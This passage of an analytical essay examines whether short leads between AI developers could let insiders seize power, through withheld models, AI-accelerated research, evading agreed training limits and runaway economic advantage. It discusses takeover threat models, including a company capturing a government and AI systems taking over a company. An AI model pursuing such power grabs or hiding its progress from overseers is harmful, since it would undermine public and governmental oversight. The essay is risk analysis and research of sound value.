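Withholding a model lengthens a lead directly, because the leader's staff can use it while everyone else waits. It may also slow followers who depend on distillation. The drawback is lost sales, because customers who want the best available model can go to a competitor. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026. Investors dislike delay too. When American companies faced possible government-controlled release delays in June, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the prospect "hugely bearish" in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

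Yet a narrow lead can give a company more reason to withhold its best model. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a company far ahead of its competitors should sell its model at a high price. One that is only slightly ahead, as it thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are, may do better to keep its best model and build products that competitors can't match with older ones. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* expects companies to earn money by using their models internally, for example in drug discovery or financial trading. Its evidence is thin, consisting of an acquisition and some rumours, but the incentive is plausible. If it is right, close competition could keep the best models out of public hands, and the argument that short leads are harmless depends on their release.

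Companies have already accepted release delays of the relevant length. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, as Cloutier and colleagues suppose, Anthropic took 114 days to release Fable 5. Some of this time goes to safety testing, but insiders can still use a model while it is being tested. People planning a takeover would need to hold the model back only for *P* + *A*, and could keep selling older models meanwhile. They would also have less reason than an ordinary executive to care about a quarter of poor results. *Model access for third parties* ranks late releases second among the causes of a gap between insiders and outsiders, behind models that are never released.

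How much withholding models slows followers depends on how heavily they rely on distillation, which is disputed. If the American agencies are right that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, withholding models could lengthen leads considerably. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts only a temporary setback, which would affect independent developers more than large technology companies with plenty of their own data.

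The clearest test so far supports the second view. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and saw no attempts to distil it, but Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had the same kind of hacking ability about five months later. However, Z.ai could learn from other companies' models, and by mid-2026 it had distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to the NSA, CISA and the FBI. Nobody has tested what would happen if every leading company held back its best models at once.

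Theft is the main risk of keeping a model secret, since a thief doesn't need it to be on sale. Longer secrecy also gives thieves more time and makes the model more valuable to steal. Theft of the weights is likely, according to one reply to Whitfill. But the thief best able to use a stolen frontier model would be a foreign government or a company with a large supply of chips, and neither has much reason to share it with the leader's opponents at home.

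### Whether it reaches those who would resist

Distillation has the same problem. Its documented beneficiaries are large Chinese companies, so it narrows the gap between countries but at first does little for judges, journalists or members of Congress. These people benefit once a follower sells access to its model or releases the weights.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objects to open-weight models because their developers can't revoke access or prevent misuse. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that supporters see this lack of control as a strength, since no single company can decide who uses the models. During a coup, a company that sided with the plotters could cut off their opponents' accounts, but it couldn't take back a model the opponents had already downloaded.

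Which version of DeepSeek-R1 people could run depended on their hardware. The full model has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, while the top gaming graphics card of the same year holds 32 gigabytes. A distilled version with 32 billion parameters fits on that card if compressed to half a byte per parameter. According to Epoch AI, this version scored 72.6% on a school maths competition before compression, compared with 79.8% for the full model. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%.

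A citizen with a good computer can run a useful AI adviser that nobody else can switch off. But a state or large company can run thousands of copies of the full model to search communications or probe networks day and night, and has staff to act on the results. Renting chips would narrow the difference, but the plotters' opponents would have to pay for them and depend on a data centre that the plotters might control.

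Diffusion can also strengthen those already in power. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a February 2026 post, says that China, Russia and other authoritarian governments already use open models for surveillance. Anthropic found a related case among the requests that DeepSeek had passed to Claude, in which engineers were building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police. It included a tool that used citizens' national ID numbers to compare their movements with police records.

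An older model also may not help against a newer one. In an exchange quoted in the February post, Daniel Kokotajlo imagines a small developer releasing a year-old model in 2028. He expects that an "army of superintelligences" would by then be at work in the economy and the military, and would probably find and stop any terrorists who used the model. The post replies that closed models aren't far enough ahead for this, and that no country could set up the necessary surveillance so quickly. They were arguing about bioweapons, but people resisting a coup would face the same difficulty if the plotters controlled the newer systems. A year-old model might still help the resisters secure their phones or check whether an order was forged, but it would be a poor match for a much more capable system planning against them.

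## What a few months are worth when AI speeds up AI research

The more AI has advanced between two models, the worse the older one does against the newer. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked under what conditions one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world. He answered by comparing the length of the *takeoff*, the time it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, with the usual lag between rival projects.

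If the takeoff lasts days or weeks and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader completes it before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, several projects advance at the same time and none gets far enough ahead. A takeoff of months or a few years could produce either result, so a lag of three to seven months might decide the outcome.

The blog post *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* argues that the debate puts too much weight on speed. Where attack is easier than defence, "a relatively small edge in some crucial competency" might be enough for a decisive advantage. Its example is an AI that releases engineered plagues and then takes over the abandoned factories. That plan would not suit a general or chief executive who wants to rule a working country. But the same reasoning applies to attacks that hit only their targets, such as computer intrusions, and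 seizing one state is far easier than dominating the world.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his retraction

In a 2019 essay about an AI takeoff that lasts years, Kokotajlo argued from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he judged that a great power 30 years ahead of its rivals could have conquered the world at several points in the past three centuries. If progress ran 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years would give the same advantage. He put the chance that a single project would gain the ability to conquer the world at 30% or more.

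The leads of 2026 are at the short end of that range. A four-month lead would be worth 3 to 33 years of progress at the Industrial Revolution's pace, and it would be worth 30 years only if progress were at least 90 times as fast as it was then. The essay equates six months with 15 to 150 years, which would make short leads more valuable, but its own ratio gives 5 to 50.

The leader would also have to keep its lead. Kokotajlo thought a company could do this by hoarding its discoveries while still using everything others published. He argued that faster research wouldn't make leaks and spying 10 to 100 times as common, because companies would still consist of ordinary people. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. The company also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries to raise money, at least for a few years.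 DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept funding it.

In early 2021 he withdrew this part of the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused an *idea lead*, measured in discoveries that only the leader has, with a lead measured in months. If everyone makes discoveries ten times as fast, the same number of secret discoveries keeps the leader ahead for only a tenth as long.

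Kokotajlo compares the rivals to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays the same. This is what happens if every project relies entirely on its own discoveries. If the leader instead makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research, most of the acceleration is like a wind that pushes both cars equally. The leader gains a little distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

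Kokotajlo didn't withdraw the claim that a lead of this length would be decisive if someone kept it. A reader then asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in months. Kokotajlo answered that it might, and called his model "a bit janky". The question matters because a shrinking lead in months is reassuring only if the leader's advantage in ability isn't growing at the same time.

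### Months against ideas

A small calculation separates the two. Suppose AI software doubles in effectiveness, meaning what it can do with a given number of chips, every *T* months. A leader that is *L* months ahead then has software

2^(*L*/*T*)

times as effective as the follower's. The table starts with a four-month lead and a doubling time of six months, then cuts the doubling time to one month in three different ways. The numbers are invented.

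| Situation | Leader's advantage | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|
| Both double every 6 months | 1.6-fold | 4 months |
| Both double every month, and the follower stays 4 months behind | 16-fold | 4 months |
| Both double every month, and the leader's stock of private ideas stays the same size | 1.6-fold | about 20 days |
| Only the leader doubles every month, for 4 months | 16-fold | 24 months at its old pace |

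A 1.6-fold advantage is about two-thirds of a doubling. If the follower doubles every month, it covers that distance in 20 days. If only the leader speeds up to that pace and the follower still takes six months per doubling, then in four months the leader completes four doublings and the follower completes two-thirds of one. Since the leader began two-thirds of a doubling ahead, it ends four doublings ahead, a distance the follower would need two years to cover.

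Release dates alone would show a four-month lag both before and after the speed-up, even if the leader's software advantage had grown from 1.6-fold to 16-fold. A 16-fold software advantage doesn't give the leader 16 times the political power, but it could mean that a court's or newspaper's own AI can no longer check the leader's AI.

If the private stock stays fixed, the leader is poorly placed to seize power, because its advantage is no bigger than before and it has 20 days to use it. AI might shorten the planning and programming, but winning over officers and manufacturing drones would still take time. The lead would therefore shrink faster than the time needed to exploit it.

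Whether followers speed up along with the leader depends largely on who can use the AI that does the research. If the leader sells access to it, followers speed up too. If the leader keeps it in-house, the leader may speed up alone, and a lead of a few months can grow into one of years.

### Countries and companies

Kokotajlo had taken his picture of a faster Industrial Revolution from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano accepted that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" and eventually win a war easily, and he expected this to take less and less time as progress sped up. But he disagreed with Kokotajlo that a company could do the same. A company that refuses to sell its technology earns less than its competitors, buys fewer chips and falls behind. To have more computing power than everyone else combined, it would already have to account for a large part of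 the world's spending.

Kokotajlo replied that investors can support a secretive project for years. He later acknowledged that this gets harder in a booming economy, where a backer who can fund the leading project one year may not be able to afford it the next. A government avoids this problem because it can tax the growing economy.

His main answer, in the *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, is that small groups often gain control of large ones. He was picturing a company that takes over the US government through technology-enhanced lobbying and activism, and perhaps "some skullduggery", rather than one that goes to war with the United States. He usually imagined that AI systems had already taken over the company.

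Christiano's economic argument doesn't rule out a company taking power by capturing a government, because the company would get the government's army and tax revenue without having to outgrow them first. The lead that matters in that case is its lead over officials, voters and investigators. Kokotajlo also thought a company could gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, since much less of its progress would then come from research its competitors could also use.

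### Small leads in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and several colleagues returned to the subject in *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month forecast written as a story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates AI research in 2027 while its Chinese rival, DeepCent, stays only months behind. By autumn, OpenBrain's AI researchers have made its software improve about 50 times as fast. One month then brings about as much progress as four years did at the old pace, so even a short lead is a strong reason to keep racing.

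Kokotajlo and his coauthors have recently said more about who would hold the resulting power. In August 2026, Kokotajlo told Lawfare that letting AI systems improve themselves as fast as possible is "a power grab" even if the company keeps perfect control of them. He said a chief executive with an army of obedient superintelligences might be able to "puppet the United States government". He ranks concentration of power second among the dangers of superintelligence, after humans losing control of it. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the sequel, recommends delaying superintelligence through an agreement with China.

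A critic complained that *AI 2027* ignored open-weight models. The scenario presents the best systems of early 2028 as terrifying, so if open-weight models stayed a year behind, almost anyone could run equally capable ones by early 2029. *AI 2027* doesn't cover what would happen then. Kokotajlo replied that there wasn't enough space, and that a year's lag during an intelligence explosion is enough to make a model irrelevant. In the ending where the race continues, he said, the leading project would realistically attack any rival that became a real threat, though few rivals would become one. When the critic asked for research supporting the claim about a year's lag, Kokotajlo pointed to the takeoff-speed forecasts behind the scenario.

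The two positions fit different rates of software progress. A model a year behind the leader's is a quarter as effective if software effectiveness doubles every six months, and about 1/4,000 as effective if it doubles every month. The measured lag is also shorter than the year they were arguing about. A seven-month lag would give the leader a 2.2-fold advantage at the slower rate and a 128-fold advantage at the faster one. Kokotajlo's dismissal of open-weight models therefore depends on a large speed-up that lasts.

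### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The most direct evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

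That estimate rests on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

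METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace, a reading that the unreleased models rule out. If he is right, the public may learn of a growing lead only after insiders have had time to use it.

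A twofold speed-up, much smaller than the sixfold one in the invented example, would cut a six-month doubling time to three months. A four-month lead would then give a 2.5-fold advantage instead of a 1.6-fold one.

OpenAI's figures show a sharper change. On 22 November it published its models' *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any later training. The test text was OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss, expressed as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

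This doesn't mean that AI made OpenAI's research seven times faster. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, a model almost three years older, although OpenAI's products had improved greatly. Most of that improvement came from later training, which pretraining loss doesn't capture. The recent pace looks so fast partly because earlier progress was so slow. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the test text was small.

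The speedup may also have an ordinary explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model at the bend in the curve as two years of research coming to fruition. If gw is right, progress should slow once OpenAI has worked through that backlog. Results from a few more models would help to show whether it does.

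Another possible explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is that it got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that each company sped up once: OpenAI's scores on Epoch's index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* partly supports this explanation. It found that the earlier acceleration coincided with reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, though one of its four measures showed no acceleration. METR's staff saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist didn't, which is a reason to give their judgement more weight, but the public data alone can't show which explanation is right.

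Followers seem to have sped up as well. If Anthropic had worked at twice its old pace for a year while a follower four months behind kept to the old pace, the follower would have ended the year eight months behind. But the lag that AISI measured in cyber skills was shorter in July 2026 than in 2025, and Raschka's latest figure for the lag in general ability is about three months. These lags between released models fit a speed-up that followers share, through distillation, published research or coding tools that anyone can buy. The lag between unreleased models could be different, and it matters more for a plot by insiders.

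### Whether the loop can feed itself

In a *software intelligence explosion*, AI systems improve AI software, and the better software improves itself faster, without additional chips. This requires each doubling of software performance to take less time than the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. After about 25 months, the software is doubling monthly. A follower that stays four months behind on the same path has a 1.6-fold disadvantage near the start, a sixfold one after 25 months and a thirtyfold one after 28. If each doubling instead took 20% longer than the last, because the easy discoveries come first, progress would slow and the disadvantage would shrink. Whether a four-month lead becomes overwhelming or fades therefore depends on a modest difference in how quickly ideas get harder to find.

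Work that AI can't speed up also limits the loop. Anthropic reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, coding agents have more than doubled what its individual researchers achieve. One objection in the discussion of Kwa's argument is that if other work took half of a researcher's time and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of that work, output couldn't more than double, however fast the coding became. An eightfold increase in code suggests that the limit isn't so strict, or that much of the additional code has little value.

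Experiments could impose a similar limit, because testing an idea about training takes chips. If experiments take up a share *e* of research time, and AI makes all the other work *k* times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by

1 / (*e* + (1 − *e*)/*k*).

If experiments take 30% of research time and don't speed up, doing everything else ten times as fast makes research 2.7 times as fast overall. Even if everything else took no time, research would be only 3.3 times as fast. At that limit, a six-month doubling time would fall to 1.8 months, and a four-month lead would give a 4.7-fold advantage. Cutting the doubling time from six months to one would take a sixfold speed-up, which is possible only if experiments take less than a sixth of research time.

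This calculation is weak because it assumes a fixed share. AI that is better at research could reduce the number of experiments each discovery needs by choosing better experiments, trying them on smaller models first and catching mistakes before they waste a run. *AI 2027* assumes that a shortage of chips slows OpenBrain, yet still projects a 50-fold speedup. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Readers have to take this finding largely on trust because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes.

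A shortage of chips slows the leader, but it slows followers with fewer chips even more, including any that have a copy of the leader's best AI researcher. The lead would then grow less explosively but be harder to close.

### Proposals to limit the jump

OpenAI published its pretraining figures to support a proposal by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggests that AI companies compare their progress and set safety standards using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In the passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, he asks companies to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading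 a model's written reasoning.

Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's models would have taken about eleven months to cross that range at their 2022 to 2025 pace, but would take about seven weeks at the pace since February. Many companies spend longer than that testing a model before release.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that companies must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't measure the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's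 GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. A limit on loss would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

Comparing companies is also awkward because models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to any fixed limit than they are. Measuring the loss per character instead of per token would remove much of this problem if the companies also used the same test text.

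Common limits would have two opposite effects on who could seize power. A leader that stops at a limit gives its followers time to catch up, so its lead in months shrinks. But Kaplan's other objection, in Lorica's account, is that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train models. They would keep these discoveries private, and a company with many of them could jump ahead as soon as the limit was lifted or it broke its promise. Leads in ideas would grow while the companies looked level on the agreed measure.

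Someone planning a coup would have a strong reason to break such a promise, and the limits Pachocki describes work only if companies keep to them. Regularly publishing loss figures, including those for unreleased models, might help even without a limit, because people who could respond would be able to see a sudden improvement inside one company. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing shows competitors where OpenAI stands. A company planning to exploit a lead would also have reason to stop publishing or to publish false figures, so outsiders would need some way to check them.

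## When a head start of months becomes lasting economic dominance

A lead in AI can also grow through reinvestment. A country whose AI does more work earns more, and it can spend the extra income on data centres that run and improve more AI. Its rivals might copy every AI model it makes and still fall further behind in wealth. Sytsma built the RAND model, published in February 2026, to find out when this would happen.

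Sytsma uses the term *decisive economic advantage* for an early AI lead that keeps widening by itself until no policy available to the follower can restore balance. The term echoes Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, but it describes resources rather than control. Sytsma leaves open whether the richer side could turn its wealth into political or military dominance.

### Three gaps between two blocs

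The model has a leader and a follower, which can be single countries or groups of countries. Each produces goods with capital, human workers and AI, and the AI can do any job that a person can. Sytsma tracks three gaps between them:

- *x*, the technology gap, is the difference in how good their AI and other production methods are.
- *z*, the deployment gap, is the difference in how much work AI does in their economies.
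- *h*, the hardware gap, is the difference in the chips, data centres and energy they have for running AI.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. Zero means parity, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has 100 times as much. If *y* is the income gap, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in *x* = *φ* + *λx*·*x* + *β* · (the smaller of *z* and *h*)

change in *z* = *ξ* + *ρ*·*x* + *λz*·*z* − *τ* · (*z* − *h*, when *z* is larger)

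change in *h* = *ψ* + *μ*·*y* + *λh*·*h*

The technology gap widens during the leader's head start and whenever the leader learns more from running AI on a larger scale. It narrows as the follower copies the leader. Learning comes only from AI that is running, so a shortage of hardware limits it.

The deployment gap widens because better AI is worth using more widely. It narrows as the follower adopts AI too or the leader runs out of hardware. The hardware gap widens when the leader invests its extra income and narrows as the follower builds its own data centres.

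| Symbol | Meaning | Range Sytsma sampled |
|---|---|---|
| *φ*, *ξ*, *ψ* | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 a year |
| *λx* | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth: negative if technology spreads, positive if better AI speeds up AI progress | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| *λz* | The same effect for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| *λh* | The same effect for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
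| *β* | How much the leader learns from wider deployment | 0 to 1 |
| *ρ* | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| *τ* | How strongly scarce hardware holds deployment back | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| *μ* | How much extra income goes into more hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| *η* | How productive one AI worker is compared with one person; it enters through *z* | 1 to 16 |

Some of these ranges have a basis in history. Sytsma took the speed at which deployment gaps close from the spread of smartphones, and the top of the range for *μ* corresponds to spending an extra 10% of national output on AI infrastructure every year, as in a wartime mobilisation. But *β* and *ρ*, which account for much of the feedback, have no precedent, so their ranges run from no effect to a very strong one.

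The income gap also depends on ordinary capital such as machines and buildings. If investors respond at once to higher productivity, *y* is *x* + *z*. If they respond slowly, the leader initially gets 70% of that advantage and gains the rest as it builds up capital. When hardware is scarce, *h* replaces *z* in both cases.

### How a lead can grow while technology spreads

Suppose that the head start is over and that technology spreads, so *λx* is negative. With plentiful hardware, the technology gap widens only if the leader learns faster than the follower copies. This requires *z*/*x* to be greater than |*λx*|/*β*. The deployment gap widens only if *z*/*x* is less than *ρ*/|*λz*|. Both gaps can widen together if some value of *z*/*x* satisfies both requirements, which is true when

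*βρ* > *λx λz*.

The left side measures how strongly deployment improves technology and better technology increases deployment, a loop Sytsma calls the development flywheel. The right side measures how strongly other forces close the two gaps.

When hardware is scarce, learning depends on how much hardware the leader has, and the leader gets more hardware by investing its income. The same reasoning then gives

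*βμ* > *λx*(*λh* + *μ*).

In this loop, income buys hardware, and the hardware runs more AI, which improves the technology and raises income again. If a lead satisfies the relevant condition, slow investment delays its runaway growth but doesn't prevent it.

Sytsma's report includes three illustrative cases in which technology spreads. The table compares the two sides of each condition.

| Case | Plentiful hardware: *βρ* against *λx λz* | Scarce hardware: *βμ* against *λx*(*λh* + *μ*) |
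|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625 | 0.0005 < 0.06 |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225 | 0.01 < 0.015 |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04 | 0.09 > 0.02 |

Whether or not hardware is scarce, the lead shrinks in the "scaling wall" case and keeps growing in the "development flywheel" case. It grows in the flywheel case even though gaps in technology, deployment and hardware would each halve in about three and a half years if left alone.

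The "stable gap" case is stable only because hardware is scarce. The leader wants to deploy more AI than it can run, and with enough chips, its lead would keep growing too. When hardware is scarce and investment is fast, the equations give the lead a half-life of about 32 years, so a lead that Sytsma counts as converging could still shape politics for a generation.

### What a longer head start changes

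Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameters drawn at random from the ranges above, 500 for each combination of investment speed and head start (3, 6, 12 or 24 months). During the head start, the leader gains a technological advantage for reasons outside the model, such as better research organisations or lighter regulation, and this advantage fades after the head start ends. In the middle of the sampled range, the leader's technology is about 13% better than the follower's after a three-month head start and 2.7 times as good after a two-year one, before any feedback.

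A three-month head start is therefore three months of pulling away from the follower, which is different from a capability lead of three months.

| Head start | Fast investment: gap converges | Fast investment: 100-fold gap within 20 years | Slow investment: gap converges | Slow investment: 100-fold gap within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
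| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

In the remaining runs, the income gap was on course to grow without limit but had not reached 100-fold by year 20. On average, the leader in these runs was only about 30% richer than the follower.

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed the share of runs that converged. This is because the equations are linear. Doubling every gap also doubles the speed at which the gaps grow or shrink. Whether they grow depends on the parameters, and the head start affects only how large they are when the feedback takes over.

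For example, suppose the logarithm of the income ratio doubles every four years. A leader that starts 10% richer than the follower becomes 100 times as rich after 22 years, just too late to be included in Sytsma's count. One that starts twice as rich reaches that ratio in 11 years. If the parameters make gaps shrink, both leads disappear.

The model's assumptions therefore partly explain its finding that the length of a head start affects the severity of the outcome but not its direction. In a nonlinear model, a longer head start could push the leader past a tipping point that a shorter one would not reach. Sytsma notes that diffusion might also get stronger as the gap widens, because the follower would have more to copy. The lead would then level off at some large size instead of growing indefinitely.

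If the leader's income were 100 times the follower's and it spent 10% of that income on hardware, its yearly hardware spending would be ten times the follower's entire national output. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, report that average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, so the ratio grew by about 0.7% a year. To go from parity to a 100-fold gap in 20 years, a leader would have to grow faster than the follower by about 26 percentage points a year on average.

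Sytsma's earlier growth model comes close to such rates only under strong assumptions. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) projected that economies in which AI agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce would have a growth advantage of 25 percentage points or more by 2045 over economies that use AI only as a tool. A leader that reached this advantage only at the end of the 20 years would fall well short of a 100-fold gap.

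### Late intervention

Sytsma also tested two responses open to a follower after letting the leader become five times as rich. The more effective one was "full-stack denial", which slows the leader's technical progress, reduces what it learns from deployment and limits its hardware. It might include controls on advanced chips and restrictions on supply chains. The milder one, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards and procurement rules to try to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

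| Response at a fivefold gap | 100-fold gap averted, self-reinforcing progress | 100-fold gap averted, no self-reinforcing progress |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The large difference comes from *λx*. Strong denial lowers it by 0.06, which has little effect on a leader whose *λx* is 0.3. When strong denial failed to prevent a 100-fold gap under self-reinforcing progress, it delayed the gap by only 1.3 years on average. Without self-reinforcing progress, the lead depends on learning and reinvestment, and strong denial cuts both by 30%. The 92.8% figure comes from only about 80 simulations, because few runs reached a 100-fold gap without self-reinforcing progress.

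In a summary of the report, Sytsma concludes that weak measures taken early work better than strong ones taken later, but the evidence is mixed. When progress was self-reinforcing, strong denial averted about 25% of cases if it began early, and its success fell quickly with delay. Without self-reinforcing progress, however, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, and the table shows that strength made a large difference.

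It is also unclear how a follower would carry out full-stack denial. The best-known controls on advanced chips are American ones aimed at China, so the current leader is the one with this tool. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income might have no comparable hold over the leader's suppliers.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

About half of the runs reached a 100-fold gap, largely because Sytsma so often allowed technology to reinforce itself. The parameter controlling this, *λx*, was equally likely to take any value between −0.30 and 0.50, so about 62.5% of draws were positive. A positive *λx* makes the lead keep growing whatever the other parameters are. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive *λx*.

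Roughly 78% of the runs with a positive *λx* reached a 100-fold gap, based on the expected number of such runs, 2,500. Of the roughly 1,500 runs in which technology spread, about 56% converged and only 82, or 5%, reached a 100-fold gap. Hardware reinvestment drove 80 of those 82. The development flywheel alone drove only two, because growing deployment usually runs into a shortage of hardware.

Readers can combine these figures with their own estimate of how likely self-reinforcing progress is. Someone who gave it a 10% chance but accepted Sytsma's other ranges would put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13%.

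Sytsma based the upper limit for *λx* on research into a software intelligence explosion. AI software doubles in effectiveness about every six months, which is growth of 1.4 a year in logarithms. Automated research that quadrupled this speed would add another 4.2 a year. Sytsma counts half of that as progress in the broader technology that raises productivity, then assumes that a quarter of the resulting advantage survives diffusion:

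4.2 × 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.5.

Estimates of how much AI progress comes from better algorithms give some support to the figure of one half, but the figure of one quarter is a guess. If only a tenth survived, the upper limit would be about 0.21, and 41% of draws would be positive instead of 62.5%.

The calculation also uses the wrong units for *λx*. It gives the difference between the two blocs' growth rates, but *λx* is that difference divided by the size of the existing gap. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. In the model, a *λx* of 0.5 therefore makes larger leads grow faster than the calculation supports, and smaller leads grow more slowly.

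The lower limit may understate how fast technology spreads. At −0.30, the technology gap halves in about 2.3 years, and no run has faster diffusion. In Gan's main scenario, diffusion closes about 10.6% of the capability gap each month, which would halve it in six and a half months. The comparison is rough because Gan chose this rate to fit a scenario and measures capability differently.

Still, if hardware is scarce, using Gan's rate in the "development flywheel" case makes the lead shrink instead of grow. The right side of the condition rises from 0.02 to about 0.13, above the left side's 0.09. Even then, the lead would take about 25 years to halve, because the leader would keep much of its hardware advantage after the follower had copied its technology.

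### A process that takes years

Even with self-reinforcing progress, the runs that reached a 100-fold gap took about ten years on average. Sytsma gives a median of about 14.5 years for runs without it, and about three years for the fastest runs. The simulations stopped at year 20, so the typical times leave out runs that would have reached the gap later, and would be longer if those runs were included.

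A leader can have political influence without being 100 times as rich. In the example where the logarithm of the income ratio doubles every four years, a leader that starts twice as rich is five times as rich after about five years. But five years is far longer than the months by which AI companies lead one another, so a plan that needs a large economic advantage works only if the lead keeps growing.

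In the model, progress is smooth and the follower never overtakes the leader through a lucky discovery. Real AI companies, however, often overtake one another. If the follower did get ahead, the same feedback would start to benefit it. A short lead might therefore decide which company becomes dominant only if the leader stayed ahead until the gap was too large for one discovery to reverse.

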